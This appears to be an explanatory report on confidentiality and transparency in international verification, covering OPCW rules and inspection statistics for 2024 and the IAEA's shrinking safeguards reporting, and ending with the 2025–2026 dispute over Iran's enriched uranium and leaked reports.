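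Publishing a document is a separate decision from removing its confidentiality label. The Director-General can approve publication alone only if the information isn't confidential and is one of three kinds: general information that doesn't concern any particular state, facts about the OPCW as an organisation, or unclassified information about a state that has asked for or agreed to its release. Anything else must go to the Executive Council or the conference.

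If the OPCW needs to release confidential information, the Director-General drafts a proposal, consults those concerned and gets the state's written consent. Where possible, the draft leaves out anything irrelevant to the purpose of the release. The OPCW can also restrict what the recipient does with the rest. If the Council took a case to the UN Security Council, for instance, delegates might see a document on a screen during the meeting without getting a copy.

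These rules give governments a great deal of control, and two others are supposed to stop them abusing it. A state may not use a classification to conceal that it is breaking the Convention, and it may not refuse consent to a release to avoid its obligations. Both rules are hard to apply, because someone who suspects that a classification hides a violation would usually have to see the document to know, and neither rule includes a test for telling an honest refusal from a dishonest one.

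A host government may object to a fact appearing in the inspectors' preliminary findings, but after full consultations the inspectors can include it if they still consider it relevant to compliance. This rule protects the flow of evidence to the OPCW but does little for the public, because a government can meet its duty by showing the inspectors everything without agreeing to publish any of it.

### What happens after a leak

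Any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information is a breach of confidentiality, regardless of motive or harm. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a violation, even if no information is disclosed. The Director-General must investigate when there is sufficient indication of a breach or violation, or when a member state alleges a breach.

The investigation starts with a preliminary review of whether there is a case to answer. If there is, staff under suspicion can lose their pay, their duties or their access to files while the investigation continues. An investigation that lasts more than three months should produce a progress report. Much like the OPCW's other findings, the final report comes in two versions. The people and governments directly involved, including any staff accused of the breach, receive the full text. Other member states can ask for a version without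 the confidential details, and the conference gets a summary.

Serving staff who breach confidentiality face ordinary disciplinary measures. For former staff, the Director-General can issue a written censure, bar them from working for the OPCW again or take away financial entitlements. If a serious breach has caused damage, the Director-General may also lift their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. Under the Convention, the OPCW itself is never liable, so a company that lost a trade secret through an inspector's carelessness would have no claim against it. The OPCW's confidentiality policy doesn't provide for compensation, though it allows the OPCW and member states to cover such matters in separate agreements.

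The Director-General personally directs these investigations, which is an obvious weakness because he or she is also responsible for the staff and for keeping the information safe. A government that made an allegation and is unhappy with the result can ask for a hearing before the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality, usually called the Confidentiality Commission. Its 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups, serve in a personal capacity and may hold no other post in the organisation. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can impose a settlement only when two states in dispute have agreed in advance to accept one.

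Routine problems seem minor. The OPCW counted ten errors by governments in handling confidential information in 2024, down from 25 the year before, and noted that the drop followed training for national officials. Cyberattacks also frequently targeted its staff, and it was still strengthening its headquarters after an intrusion in December 2021. The leak of internal papers about an alleged chemical attack at Douma, in Syria, tested the rules much more publicly.

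All these procedures deal with the disclosure of information that should have stayed confidential. The Confidentiality Commission hears disputes between states, or between a state and the OPCW. A journalist or researcher who thinks the OPCW has withheld something it should have published cannot bring a complaint to the Commission.

### What the OPCW published about 2024

The main public account of the OPCW's work is its yearly report on the implementation of the Convention. The 2024 report is dated 27 November 2025, almost 11 months after the year ended. It is a document of the conference of all parties, which is probably why it can include details about named states that the Director-General could not publish alone.

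Inspectors visited 200 industrial sites that year. They recorded no "uncertainties" at any of them, but 11 inspections left issues that needed further attention. In 108 cases, more than half, the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Three other-chemical plants turned out not to be subject to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. The OPCW doesn't explain in this passage how an issue differs from an uncertainty, and it doesn't identify the states or companies.

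It does give enough figures to show how thin the coverage is. At the end of 2024, 80 states had 5,072 industrial facilities that were open to inspection, so inspectors reached about 4 per cent of them. They concentrated on the most dangerous chemicals:

| Type of industrial site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their closest ingredients | 28 | 11 | 39% |
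| Schedule 2: other listed chemicals of significant risk | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3: listed chemicals that industry makes in bulk | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other plants making organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At the 2024 rate, visiting every plant in the last group once would take more than 30 years. The OPCW's budget sets the number of inspections in advance, so the total of 200 shows that the secretariat carried out its plan, not how much checking the industry needs.

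When one member state sells certain listed chemicals to another, both have to declare the quantity. For 2023, the declarations showed discrepancies in 567 of the 807 declared transfers above the reporting threshold, or 70 per cent. Paperwork mistakes may account for most of these, but readers can't confirm this from the published totals. The discrepancies involved 89 states, which the OPCW doesn't name in the passage giving these figures. In principle, a government could look for some of the discrepancies itself, since it is entitled to see the declarations from both sides of a sale.

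Many states also submit their declarations late. Of the 102 that submitted yearly declarations on past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline. The secretariat reports on this separately to the Executive Council, in documents such as the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), which is public.

The secretariat also gives member states a yearly Verification Implementation Report, which the public doesn't receive. The requirement to supply governments with general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification covers this kind of document. Member states can also compare the report with the declarations themselves, an advantage at least as important as receiving the report, while a public reader who learns that 11 inspections raised issues has no other source to consult.

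The IAEA's public statement names states but withholds many of the figures, so readers learn where a country stands but little about why. On the chemical industry, the OPCW publishes figures for late declarations, mismatched trade and inspections with open issues, but mostly doesn't name the states involved. Its readers get a fair idea of how well the system works overall, but can say almost nothing about a particular country.

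A country can publish information about its own compliance. British law requires a minister to report to Parliament every year on how the country is carrying out the Convention. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) covers declarations, inspections and licences. Because the government is describing its own conduct, such a report carries less weight than an inspector's finding.

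### No yearly verdict on each state

The OPCW doesn't publish a yearly compliance conclusion for each member. An annex to its report on 2024 lists all 193 members but gives only the dates they signed and joined. The report has no equivalent of the IAEA's groups of states whose nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

This spares the OPCW one of the IAEA's problems. For years, the IAEA issued a conclusion about countries it had no right to inspect, because its system required one. The OPCW can simply report the number of inspections. But readers then can't tell a state whose plants passed several inspections from one that no inspector visited that year, because the OPCW rates neither.

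The OPCW does publish verdicts when it has a specific task to finish, such as certifying that a weapons plant no longer exists. In the report on 2024, the clearest verdict on a whole country is the Director-General's finding that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete". That finding comes from a document with the letters "HP" in its reference number, which appear to stand for Highly Protected. If so, the OPCW published a single conclusion from a confidential document. It evidently can publish a judgement on a named state without releasing the evidence, but it doesn't do so for all its members every year.

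The OPCW sometimes makes a much broader claim. In a text hosted by the UN disarmament office, it describes its activities as ensuring that listed chemicals are "not diverted for illicit uses by anyone". This makes more sense as a description of what the checks are meant to achieve than as a finding. Taken literally, it covers the whole world, while the IAEA's broader conclusion covers only states that have qualified for it. Visits to 4 per cent of industrial sites and trade records that often disagree can't support such a claim.

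### The state with no name

Under these rules, the OPCW does not name one of the eight chemical weapons possessors. It calls the country "State Party" because the country asked for its name to be classified as Highly Protected. The OPCW lists the other seven in alphabetical order and puts the unnamed one first, so its position gives no clue to the first letter of its name.

Under the policy, the Highly Protected level is meant for information that would cause serious damage if it got out. But a state chooses the level for the information it provides, and the policy's criteria and examples don't override that choice. The country therefore didn't have to persuade anyone that publishing its name would do such damage. The secrecy also continued after the weapons were gone, because the label stays until the state agrees in writing to remove it, unless the state set a time limit at the start.

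Every member state is entitled to the others' initial declarations about chemical weapons, even highly classified ones. At least 192 other governments should therefore be able to find out which country was the eighth possessor. The classification mainly keeps the name from the public and from the few countries outside the Convention.

The published totals protect the size of the unnamed state's stockpile less well than its name. For each agent, the OPCW gives the combined amount that the eight states declared, down to the kilogram, such as 15,047.041 tonnes of sarin and 17,439.877 tonnes of sulfur mustard. An analyst with equally exact figures for the seven named states could subtract them to find what the eighth had held. Governments may publish their own figures, and each one that does makes this calculation easier. Iraq is less of an obstacle than the other named states because the OPCW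 leaves the remnants of Iraq's old weapons out of the total.

Rounding the totals to the nearest thousand tonnes would have prevented this, since a small stockpile would disappear in the rounding. The exact figures show that the amount destroyed matches the amount declared for every agent, but they also make the subtraction possible. Even a perfect calculation would reveal only the stockpile's size and contents, leaving 186 parties that might have owned it.

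Researchers outside the OPCW, including the Arms Control Association in Washington, have reported a widespread belief that the country is South Korea. If that belief is correct, the reason for the secrecy may have been national security rather than trade secrets or embarrassment. North Korea isn't among the 193 parties, so it has no right to see South Korea's declaration, and the South Korean government may not have wanted it to know what weapons the South had or was giving up. The stockpile is now gone and the identification is easy to find, so the label can't be protecting much any more.

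## Can outsiders tell whether an IAEA conclusion is well founded?

The IAEA's yearly statement reports what the agency concluded about a state but not how thoroughly inspectors checked. Governments used to get some of this information from the restricted Safeguards Implementation Report, which showed how often inspectors had done everything the agency required of them at each kind of plant. The agency had dropped those figures by the report for 2015, so member states now have to take more of its work on trust, as the public always has.

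Governments had complained about this long before. In *Information Regarding Staff's Efforts to Obtain Information on Implementation of International Safeguards*, Gossick (1978), a US nuclear regulator, circulated a draft government plan for strengthening the safeguards system. According to the plan, neither the member states nor the Board had received enough information through formal channels to judge whether safeguards were effective. The IAEA had only just started producing implementation reports. The first, covering 1976, described problems without naming the states involved, and the plan called for more detail in later reports on poor accounting and obstructed inspectors.

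### How the agency scored its own inspections

From the late 1980s, the IAEA used a common rulebook, the Safeguards Criteria, which specified how often inspectors should visit each type of plant and how much they should check. Inspectors had two goals at every plant.

To meet the quantity goal, inspectors had to check enough to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity of material, roughly enough for one bomb, during the accounting period (usually a year). To meet the timeliness goal, they had to check often enough to catch a sudden removal before the state could make a weapon from the material. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the intervals: one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

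The rulebook also set the probability that inspectors would detect a diversion, if one had taken place, at 90, 50 or 20 per cent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. At the lowest level, inspectors could follow the rulebook fully and still have an 80 per cent chance of missing a diversion during that inspection.

The agency then graded the results. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal if they satisfied every requirement for all the material at the plant. They partly met it if they had at least covered the most likely ways of taking material, and otherwise they missed it. To partly meet the timeliness goal, they had to carry out the required checks in more than 70 per cent of the periods concerned.

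### Three reports compared

In *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017), Olli Heinonen compared the restricted reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015. He had once run the IAEA's safeguards department and by then worked for an American think tank.

For 2000, the agency reported on 276 facilities with direct-use material, which a state could put into a bomb without enriching it further or irradiating it in a reactor. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88 per cent of them, partly met it at 7 per cent and missed it at the rest, about 14 facilities. They fully met the timeliness goal at 85 per cent. The agency also gave results by type of plant, which showed that inspectors missed the quantity goal at three of nine enrichment plants. It analysed the reasons for each failure without identifying the plant or the country.

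In the report for 2010, the agency said only whether inspectors had met their "objectives" at a plant. It no longer separated quantity from timeliness or gave results for direct-use material. In the report for 2015 it gave no results at all. The figures for plants that convert uranium or make reactor fuel show the change:

| Report for | Plants | What member states could read |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 38 | Quantity goal fully met at 34, partly at 2, missed at 2; timeliness goal fully met at all 38 |
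| 2010 | 37 in one group of states, 31 of them evaluated | Objectives met at 23; 127 inspections taking 877 person-days |
| 2015 | 39 in the same group, 29 of them evaluated | 139 inspections taking 924 person-days; no results |

The last two rows cover the group of states that had the broader conclusion and the lighter inspections that come with it. Adding the other groups for 2010 gives 41 successes at 52 evaluated plants, or 79 per cent. In 2000 inspectors had fully met the quantity goal at 89 per cent of such plants. The two measures differ, so the lower figure may not mean a decline, and the same comparison for enrichment plants shows an improvement, from six out of nine to 11 out of 14. After 2010 even this rough comparison is impossible. A delegate could see from the report for 2015 that inspectors had spent more days at fuel plants than in 2010, but not whether those days were enough.

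According to Heinonen, the agency's internal guidelines still required inspectors to meet minimum quantity and timeliness goals, but the agency no longer included the results in the report. Over the same years it added more financial information, which helps governments see what their contributions paid for but does little to help them judge whether the conclusions are sound.

Heinonen's own tables need to be read with some care. In the table for 2000, the results for power reactors add up to 184, but the agency had only 182 under safeguards. The error hardly affects the argument, but readers can't correct it without seeing the restricted original.

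The problem remained in 2020, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative published *The Future of IAEA Safeguards*, by American and Russian specialists. In one chapter, Valery Bytchkov and Jill Cooley found that the IAEA's annual report gave little detail on how well the agency was meeting its objectives. They thought member states could not use the annual report to establish that the conclusion for each state was technically sound.

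### From one rulebook to a plan for each state

The change is partly due to how the agency plans its work. Its rulebook treated similar plants alike wherever they were. In 1991 the agency gave member states a copy so that they could judge its procedures. A government could then compare what inspectors were supposed to do with how often they had done it.

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the same year showed the limits of checking plants one by one. The agency began to look at each state as a whole, and in 2001 it introduced the first state-level approaches, which are plans that analysts tailor to each country's possible routes to a bomb. Suppose a state has a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could divert some uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor, and extract plutonium from them at another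 secret site. The agency aims to detect each step. The old inspection methods work for the steps at the two declared sites, but for the secret ones the agency needs other evidence, such as dust samples from research laboratories and published scientific work.

By the end of 2019, the IAEA had tailored plans for 131 states with comprehensive agreements, which together held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in all such states. It adopted these plans partly for financial reasons. The amount of material under safeguards grew by 14 per cent in the five years to 2014, and the agency's resources did not keep pace. The plans let it cut inspections where it thought they added least.

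Outsiders can't compare the agency's work with these plans because the plans are internal documents. Bytchkov and Cooley write that even the state concerned doesn't see its own. They also write that each plan depends on the team's judgement of what the state can technically do and how long it would need to acquire a missing skill. Two teams could therefore plan different amounts of checking for fairly similar countries, and no government could notice.

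### Russia's objection and the agency's answer

In 2012 several states complained that the agency had never clearly described its new system. Russia also wanted member states to approve it formally. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that the agency had called its approach "information-driven" and that Russian diplomats began calling it "intelligence-driven". They feared that the agency might act on bad information from the United States and its allies, giving those countries a pretext to interfere in states friendly to Russia. Iran's ambassador repeated the charge in the boardroom, claiming to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned countries.

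Both governments had obvious interests at stake. Iran, for example, was under investigation. But Hibbs thought the agency had sound reasons for the change and still faulted it for failing to explain itself to its members. When inspections followed a rulebook, a government could at least show that the agency had treated it differently from its neighbour. Under tailored plans, different treatment is normal, so a government that suspects bias needs to know why it was treated differently.

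The secretariat held six technical meetings with member states in 2014 and then issued the supplementary document, which runs to more than 60 pages. In it the IAEA stated that the new approach gave neither side any new rights or obligations. It ruled out judgements about a state's intentions when analysts worked out routes to a bomb. It also limited the characteristics of a state that analysts could take into account to six:

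- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn
- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its system for accounting for nuclear material
- whether the agency can use particular methods there, such as unannounced inspections
- how the state cooperates with the agency
- the agency's past experience in the country

This was a good answer to the fear that the agency was giving itself new powers. In 2015 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of the agency's member states, told it to keep strictly to existing agreements and to consult states about their plans. The answer to concerns about bias was weaker. Bytchkov and Cooley note that some states doubted whether anyone could assess cooperation or a national accounting system objectively, and that it was unclear how analysts used such factors in any given case.

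On whether governments could check the results, the document promised that the agency would "continue" to report its performance, along with any areas of difficulty, in the yearly implementation report. Heinonen found no goal results in the report for 2015, the year after that promise. The agency may have meant other measures of performance, but a delegate reading the promise in 2014 would hardly have expected the goal results to disappear.

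Governments that support the state-level concept also want to know more about it. In 2024 the General Conference still welcomed the clarifications made in 2014, as the IAEA recorded in 2025. At the June 2026 Board meeting, the European Union supported the concept and said it looked forward to more information.

### The case for publishing less

A government planning to divert material would want to know when inspectors will come, how likely they are to notice, and where they fell short last year. The IAEA deliberately keeps governments uncertain about its inspections. By 2014, it had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities and short-notice inspections at 46. Publishing its inspection plan for a state would tell a government that wanted to cheat which diversion routes inspectors watch least.

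That is a good reason to protect the plans, but it applies much less to past results. Nobody could work out from a figure such as 34 out of 38 which four fuel plants had fallen short. The risk is greater in small categories. The report for 2000 listed only four reprocessing plants under safeguards, and inspectors had missed the quantity goal at one of them, so an expert might have guessed which. The agency could merge small categories to reduce that risk, without dropping the whole table.

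Another objection is that people would misread the figures. Heinonen, who wants the agency to publish them again, stresses that a missed goal is not evidence of diversion. It may mean that equipment broke down or that an operator was slow to cooperate. The agency first confirms the failure, then looks for the cause, asks the state to fix it and considers whether it affects the conclusion. A headline about missed goals at a third of enrichment plants would convey none of this. But inspectors who haven't finished their checks have weaker grounds for saying that nothing was wrong, and readers would want to know that. The agency's report for 2000 gave the reasons along with the figures, which seems a better way to prevent misunderstanding than withholding the figures.

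The hardest argument to answer is that inspectors need to use judgement because the old scores covered only declared plants. In Iraq before 1991, inspectors could have met every goal at the declared sites and learned nothing of the hidden programme. Evidence about secret sites is fragmentary and can't be expressed as a percentage, because nobody knows how many such sites exist. In the 2014 document, the agency kept detection probabilities for declared plants but said it would describe its work on undeclared activity in more general terms.

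So no score could confirm the broader conclusion. But the agency still has numerical targets for declared plants, so this doesn't explain why it stopped reporting scores for them. The agency could also still admit in words that it might be wrong, as it once did. In its statement for 1991, it warned that states could break their agreements "without detection by the Agency", particularly at undeclared sites. In a 2002 document, it still described all safeguards conclusions as subject to uncertainty. Mark Hibbs and three co-authors suggested in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's volume that the agency repeat this caveat in its yearly reports.

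### Attempts to open the files

In February 1996 the secretariat proposed releasing most Board documents two years after the year of issue. It noted that nobody had ever defined the labels "restricted" and "for official use only". According to McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, the Board adopted a similar policy but never published it, and released very few documents over the next 19 years. Reports on Iran were the main exception. If the Board had followed the policy, readers could have seen what delegates asked about a conclusion and how the secretariat replied. They still couldn't have checked the inspection results, because the proposal exempted the Safeguards Implementation Report.

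Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, said in 2015 that the secretariat had proposed many times to release that report as well. The Board still publishes only the usual opening parts, which are all that the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna asked it to publish in June 2026. Full release would show the public how many inspections each state received and how promptly it sent its accounts. Releasing the full report for 2000 would also have shown how often inspectors met their goals. Releasing a report like the one for 2015 would do less good, because by then the agency had removed those results even from the restricted text.

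Records from individual inspections would reveal more. McIntosh and Burr found one in the US National Archives, about a research reactor in Taiwan in the mid-1970s. The agency's cameras there had failed, so inspectors took extensive radiation measurements of the spent fuel to test the operators' account of how they had used it, and the agency replaced the cameras with closed-circuit television. Soon afterwards, inspectors detected irregular activities at the reactor, which raised questions about the earlier inspection. The report lets a historian see what evidence the inspectors relied on and where it might have been inadequate, which a one-sentence conclusion about Taiwan would not have shown. The 1996 policy would not have made the report public, since it covered only documents of the Board and its committees.

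Pierre Goldschmidt of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, wanted the agency to name more states. The restricted report for 2012 had leaked to the press shortly after the Board discussed it, and Goldschmidt (2013), in *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, used it to call for closer scrutiny of four countries whose accounting reports had arrived more than 40 days late:

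| State | Late reports | Share of the state's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | More than 180 | 18% |
| Egypt | 20 | 4% |
| Thailand | 16 | 81% |
| Syria | 2 | 100% |

The table also shows how naming states can mislead. Brazil has the most late documents and Syria the highest percentage, but Syria's 100 per cent amounts to two documents. Goldschmidt was more concerned that, in the same report, the agency said several states had delayed inspectors, restricted their work or refused environmental samples, without naming them. He asked it to identify those that had done so deliberately and without good reason. He also wanted it to name any state whose problems might point to undeclared nuclear work, possibly in the public part of the report. Readers could then have compared a state's conduct with the conclusion it received.

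Until the Board agrees to publish more, outsiders depend on leaks and former officials. Heinonen's tables come from restricted reports. The law blog that has the 2014 clarification also has a copy of the 2019 report with Tariq Rauf's notes, and the agency had marked both documents as restricted. Leaks can show how widespread a problem is. Goldschmidt notes that, in its report for 2012, the agency said 22 states with additional protocols had sent none of the declarations due that year, and 16 of them had never sent even their first. But leaks are irregular, and whoever supplies them chooses which years and pages the public sees.

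States are also free to publish their own files, including the technical results that the agency reports to them. Readers could then see what inspectors had measured at a country's declared plants. Baldwin gives no example of a government publishing its IAEA results and expects voluntary information to be "anecdotal or suggestive" in most cases. Readers would also need a way to confirm that the published files had not been altered. Governments with something to hide would presumably publish nothing, or only the results from favourable years.

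The American and Russian specialists made several proposals that would give governments more information without giving the public much. They wanted the agency to report results for each state, either in the yearly report or in another one for member states. Some suggested reviving the Safeguards Technical Report, a classified companion volume that the agency had abolished some years earlier. With these changes, a delegation could again compare the work done in a country with the conclusion about it.

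Several of them also suggested appointing a "safeguards auditor". Auditors from outside the safeguards department already review its procedures from time to time, but an agency can follow its procedures and still plan too few inspections. An auditor with access to the tailored plans and the results could tell governments whether each state had been checked sufficiently, without revealing the plans. When Bytchkov and Cooley wrote in 2020, nobody had independently assessed how effective those plans were.

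## What happened to confidentiality in the dispute over Iran?

Readers can find the IAEA's reasoning on Iran outside the yearly statement, in the reports the Director General sends to the Board before its quarterly meetings. These country reports give dates, places and amounts in kilograms. They start out restricted, like the full Safeguards Implementation Report, but news agencies quote them within hours and the Board has released several in full.

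### From restricted report to public document

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Director General's report for the June 2026 meeting, is dated 4 June and marked "For official use only". The Associated Press saw a copy and quoted from it the same day, as JNS noted in *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. The Board lifted the restriction on 10 June. Iran Watch, a website run by an American research group, now hosts the full text, and its first page shows both the old marking and the new one.

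The press had the main finding, that the agency could no longer track Iran's enriched uranium, six days early. The full text gives the agency's evidence. The agency estimated that Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. According to a footnote, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, so the other 8 kg was an estimate even before the war. The agency also listed all 22 declared facilities by whether it thought the bombing had affected them. It described satellite images from early 2026 that showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium.

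A country can normally veto the release of such figures. But in June 2025, when the Board ordered the release of the Director General's reports on this dispute, its resolution did not mention any agreement from Iran. The Board evidently treats publication in such cases as its own decision. In November 2025 it also told the Director General to include the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium in his reports.

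News agencies are even faster than the June example suggests. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) was online by 10:24 a.m. on 13 November, the day the IAEA sent out its second report after the June one. The Associated Press published Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) about an hour later. On 15 November, three days before the Board met to discuss the report, an Iranian spokesman rejected the "confidential" document at a press conference. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) covered the press conference and took its account of the report from Reuters.

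Leaked quotations are a poor substitute for the document. Reuters quoted the IAEA as calling the missing uranium a matter of "serious proliferation concern", while the Associated Press quoted only "proliferation concern". They may have been quoting different passages. Diplomats read a good deal into whether a word like "serious" appears, and a reader with only the two news stories can't tell which wording is right.

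Iran itself has helped to publicise restricted findings. The agency finished a long report on Iran's past activities on 31 May 2025, but the Board did not release it until 12 June. On 3 June, Iran had the agency circulate a rebuttal marked for general distribution, the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The rebuttal answered the report almost paragraph by paragraph, so readers learned from it that the agency had raised claims about a disc of uranium metal and about neutron sources set off by explosives. Publishing it was probably sensible for a government that expected the accusations to leak anyway.

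### What the Board found, and when

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued on 31 May 2025, is usually called the comprehensive assessment. The Board had asked for it the previous November. The Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had been part of a structured secret programme until the early 2000s, and that Iran had then kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The agency did not know where these items went afterwards and could not determine whether the undeclared material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards.

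On 12 June the Board found in a resolution (IAEA, 2025) that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared material constituted "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement. The Board had to report this finding to the UN Security Council but put off deciding when.

Also on 12 June, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the Israeli attack began first. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors. In early July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Iran and the agency met in Cairo and agreed on procedures for new inspections. On 20 November, the Board passed another resolution against Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. The United States and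 Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

The Board voted four times on Iran between June 2025 and September 2026:

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance and deferred the report to the Security Council | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded information on the uranium and the bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
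| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the 2025 finding and regretted that Iran had not put matters right | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Diplomats gave the first of these counts to AFP, which reported it in *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The November count comes from JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). The June 2026 figures are in a footnote to the resolution, which the IAEA (2026) derestricted on the day of the vote. The September count again comes from diplomats at the closed meeting, reported in Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

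The resolutions show that the Board made the finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025, before the bombing began, because of Iran's conduct over the old undeclared sites. The resolution passed a year later "recalls" that finding and makes no new one, although it does count the lack of access since the war among Iran's failures to remedy its non-compliance. Published accounts disagree about which resolution contained the finding. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) wrongly dates it to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed facilities.

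According to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei argued in September that there was no basis for the referral, since the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. This is a reasonable answer to the complaints about access that the Board added later. But the original finding came before the attacks, so they can't explain why Iran had failed to account for uranium particles that inspectors had been asking about for six years.

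The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which sponsored the September resolution, described reporting the finding as a mandatory duty. They said, in an account the UK government published, that the Board had let five meetings pass without reporting it, to give Iran time to change course. Russia and China can veto any action in the Security Council. By November, neither the threat of referral nor the referral itself had restored inspections. When the agency reported on 13 November, it still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power station, which was undamaged.

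### Iran's charge that the agency leaks

Iran has made several accusations against the agency, and the evidence for them varies. The most serious came two days before the finding of non-compliance. According to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, an Iranian intelligence source claimed that the agency had secretly given Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iran claimed to have learned this from a large collection of documents taken from Israel.

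Iranian media then published some of the documents. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, described a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the agency asked Rafael Grossi for a meeting, and emails between the ambassador and an academic about panel discussions. Ambassadors in Vienna routinely ask for meetings. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the first batch. Neither outlet is neutral, but a government with proof of such a betrayal would be very unlikely to start by publishing a request for a meeting.

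The complaint about leaks to the press is much better founded. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, Iran's ambassador Kazem Gharibabadi objected, correctly, that reports reached the media before the Board had declassified them. He held the agency primarily responsible, and also criticised how it informs its members and how much detail it gives them. The agency has about 180 member states, and the secretariat can't stop a delegation that receives a report from showing it to a journalist. Its only option would be to write reports on the assumption that they will leak, which would mean leaving out some of what the Board has asked for.

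Shortly before the September 2026 vote, Iran also said that earlier breaches of confidentiality had exposed information that was later used to sabotage its facilities (IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026). Testing this claim would require knowing which information leaked and whether the saboteurs could have obtained it elsewhere. The Board's resolutions regularly commend the secretariat's "professional, independent and impartial" work, but this praise expresses the majority's confidence and does not amount to an investigation.

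By November 2026 Iran had a better argument, which held even if everyone followed the rules. As a Board member, the United States is entitled to the agency's reports on Iran, and it had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. It was also offering up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes an Iranian statement that there was no solid guarantee that what inspectors learned "would not be used for further attacks".

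The four Western governments replied that no technical reason prevented inspectors from going back and that Iran was stonewalling. Grossi maintains that Iran's safeguards obligations remain in force whatever the circumstances. Legally this seems right, since neither side has relied on any clause suspending the agreement in wartime. But it doesn't answer the point about targeting. Satellites can photograph a tunnel entrance, but an inspector could establish whether several hundred kilograms of uranium are behind it, and the Board has specifically asked for "locations". Iran may also be keeping inspectors out because it wants to keep the uranium.

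A narrower report might remove some of the excuse. The agency could tell the Board how much uranium it had accounted for without revealing the exact building, as the layered approach to disclosure would allow. The Board would first have to change its request of November 2025. Iran would still have to trust the inspectors, whom it accuses of working for Israel, and it might refuse this arrangement too.

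### Evidence from other countries' spies

The agency began to rely openly on information from governments after 1991, when Iraq's secret programme came to light. Maslov and Ustinov, then diplomats at Russia's mission in Vienna writing in a personal capacity, give a Russian view of this history in *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020). Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Board that the agency would have been a "paper tiger" if it had been limited to what officials in Baghdad chose to tell it. He proposed a unit of two specialists who would report directly to him, receive intelligence from member states and advise whether to use it.

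Western governments supported Blix. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, objected that the agency would come to depend on information from national intelligence services. In 1992 the Board confirmed that inspectors could look for undeclared material, but it never settled how the agency should obtain or handle intelligence. Using intelligence became routine anyway. In 2010 the parties to the NPT jointly called on states to tell the agency about their concerns over other countries' compliance.

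Much of the current case against Iran stems from one such source. In April 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, announced that Israeli agents had stolen half a ton of documents on Iran's nuclear work. Israel gave the material to the agency. That September Netanyahu complained at the UN that inspectors had not visited any new sites. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, replied that the agency took no information at face value and sent inspectors only when it needed to. When Grossi asked Iran for access to two undeclared locations in 2020, he referred to a "rigorous corroboration process" but did not mention the documents from Israel.

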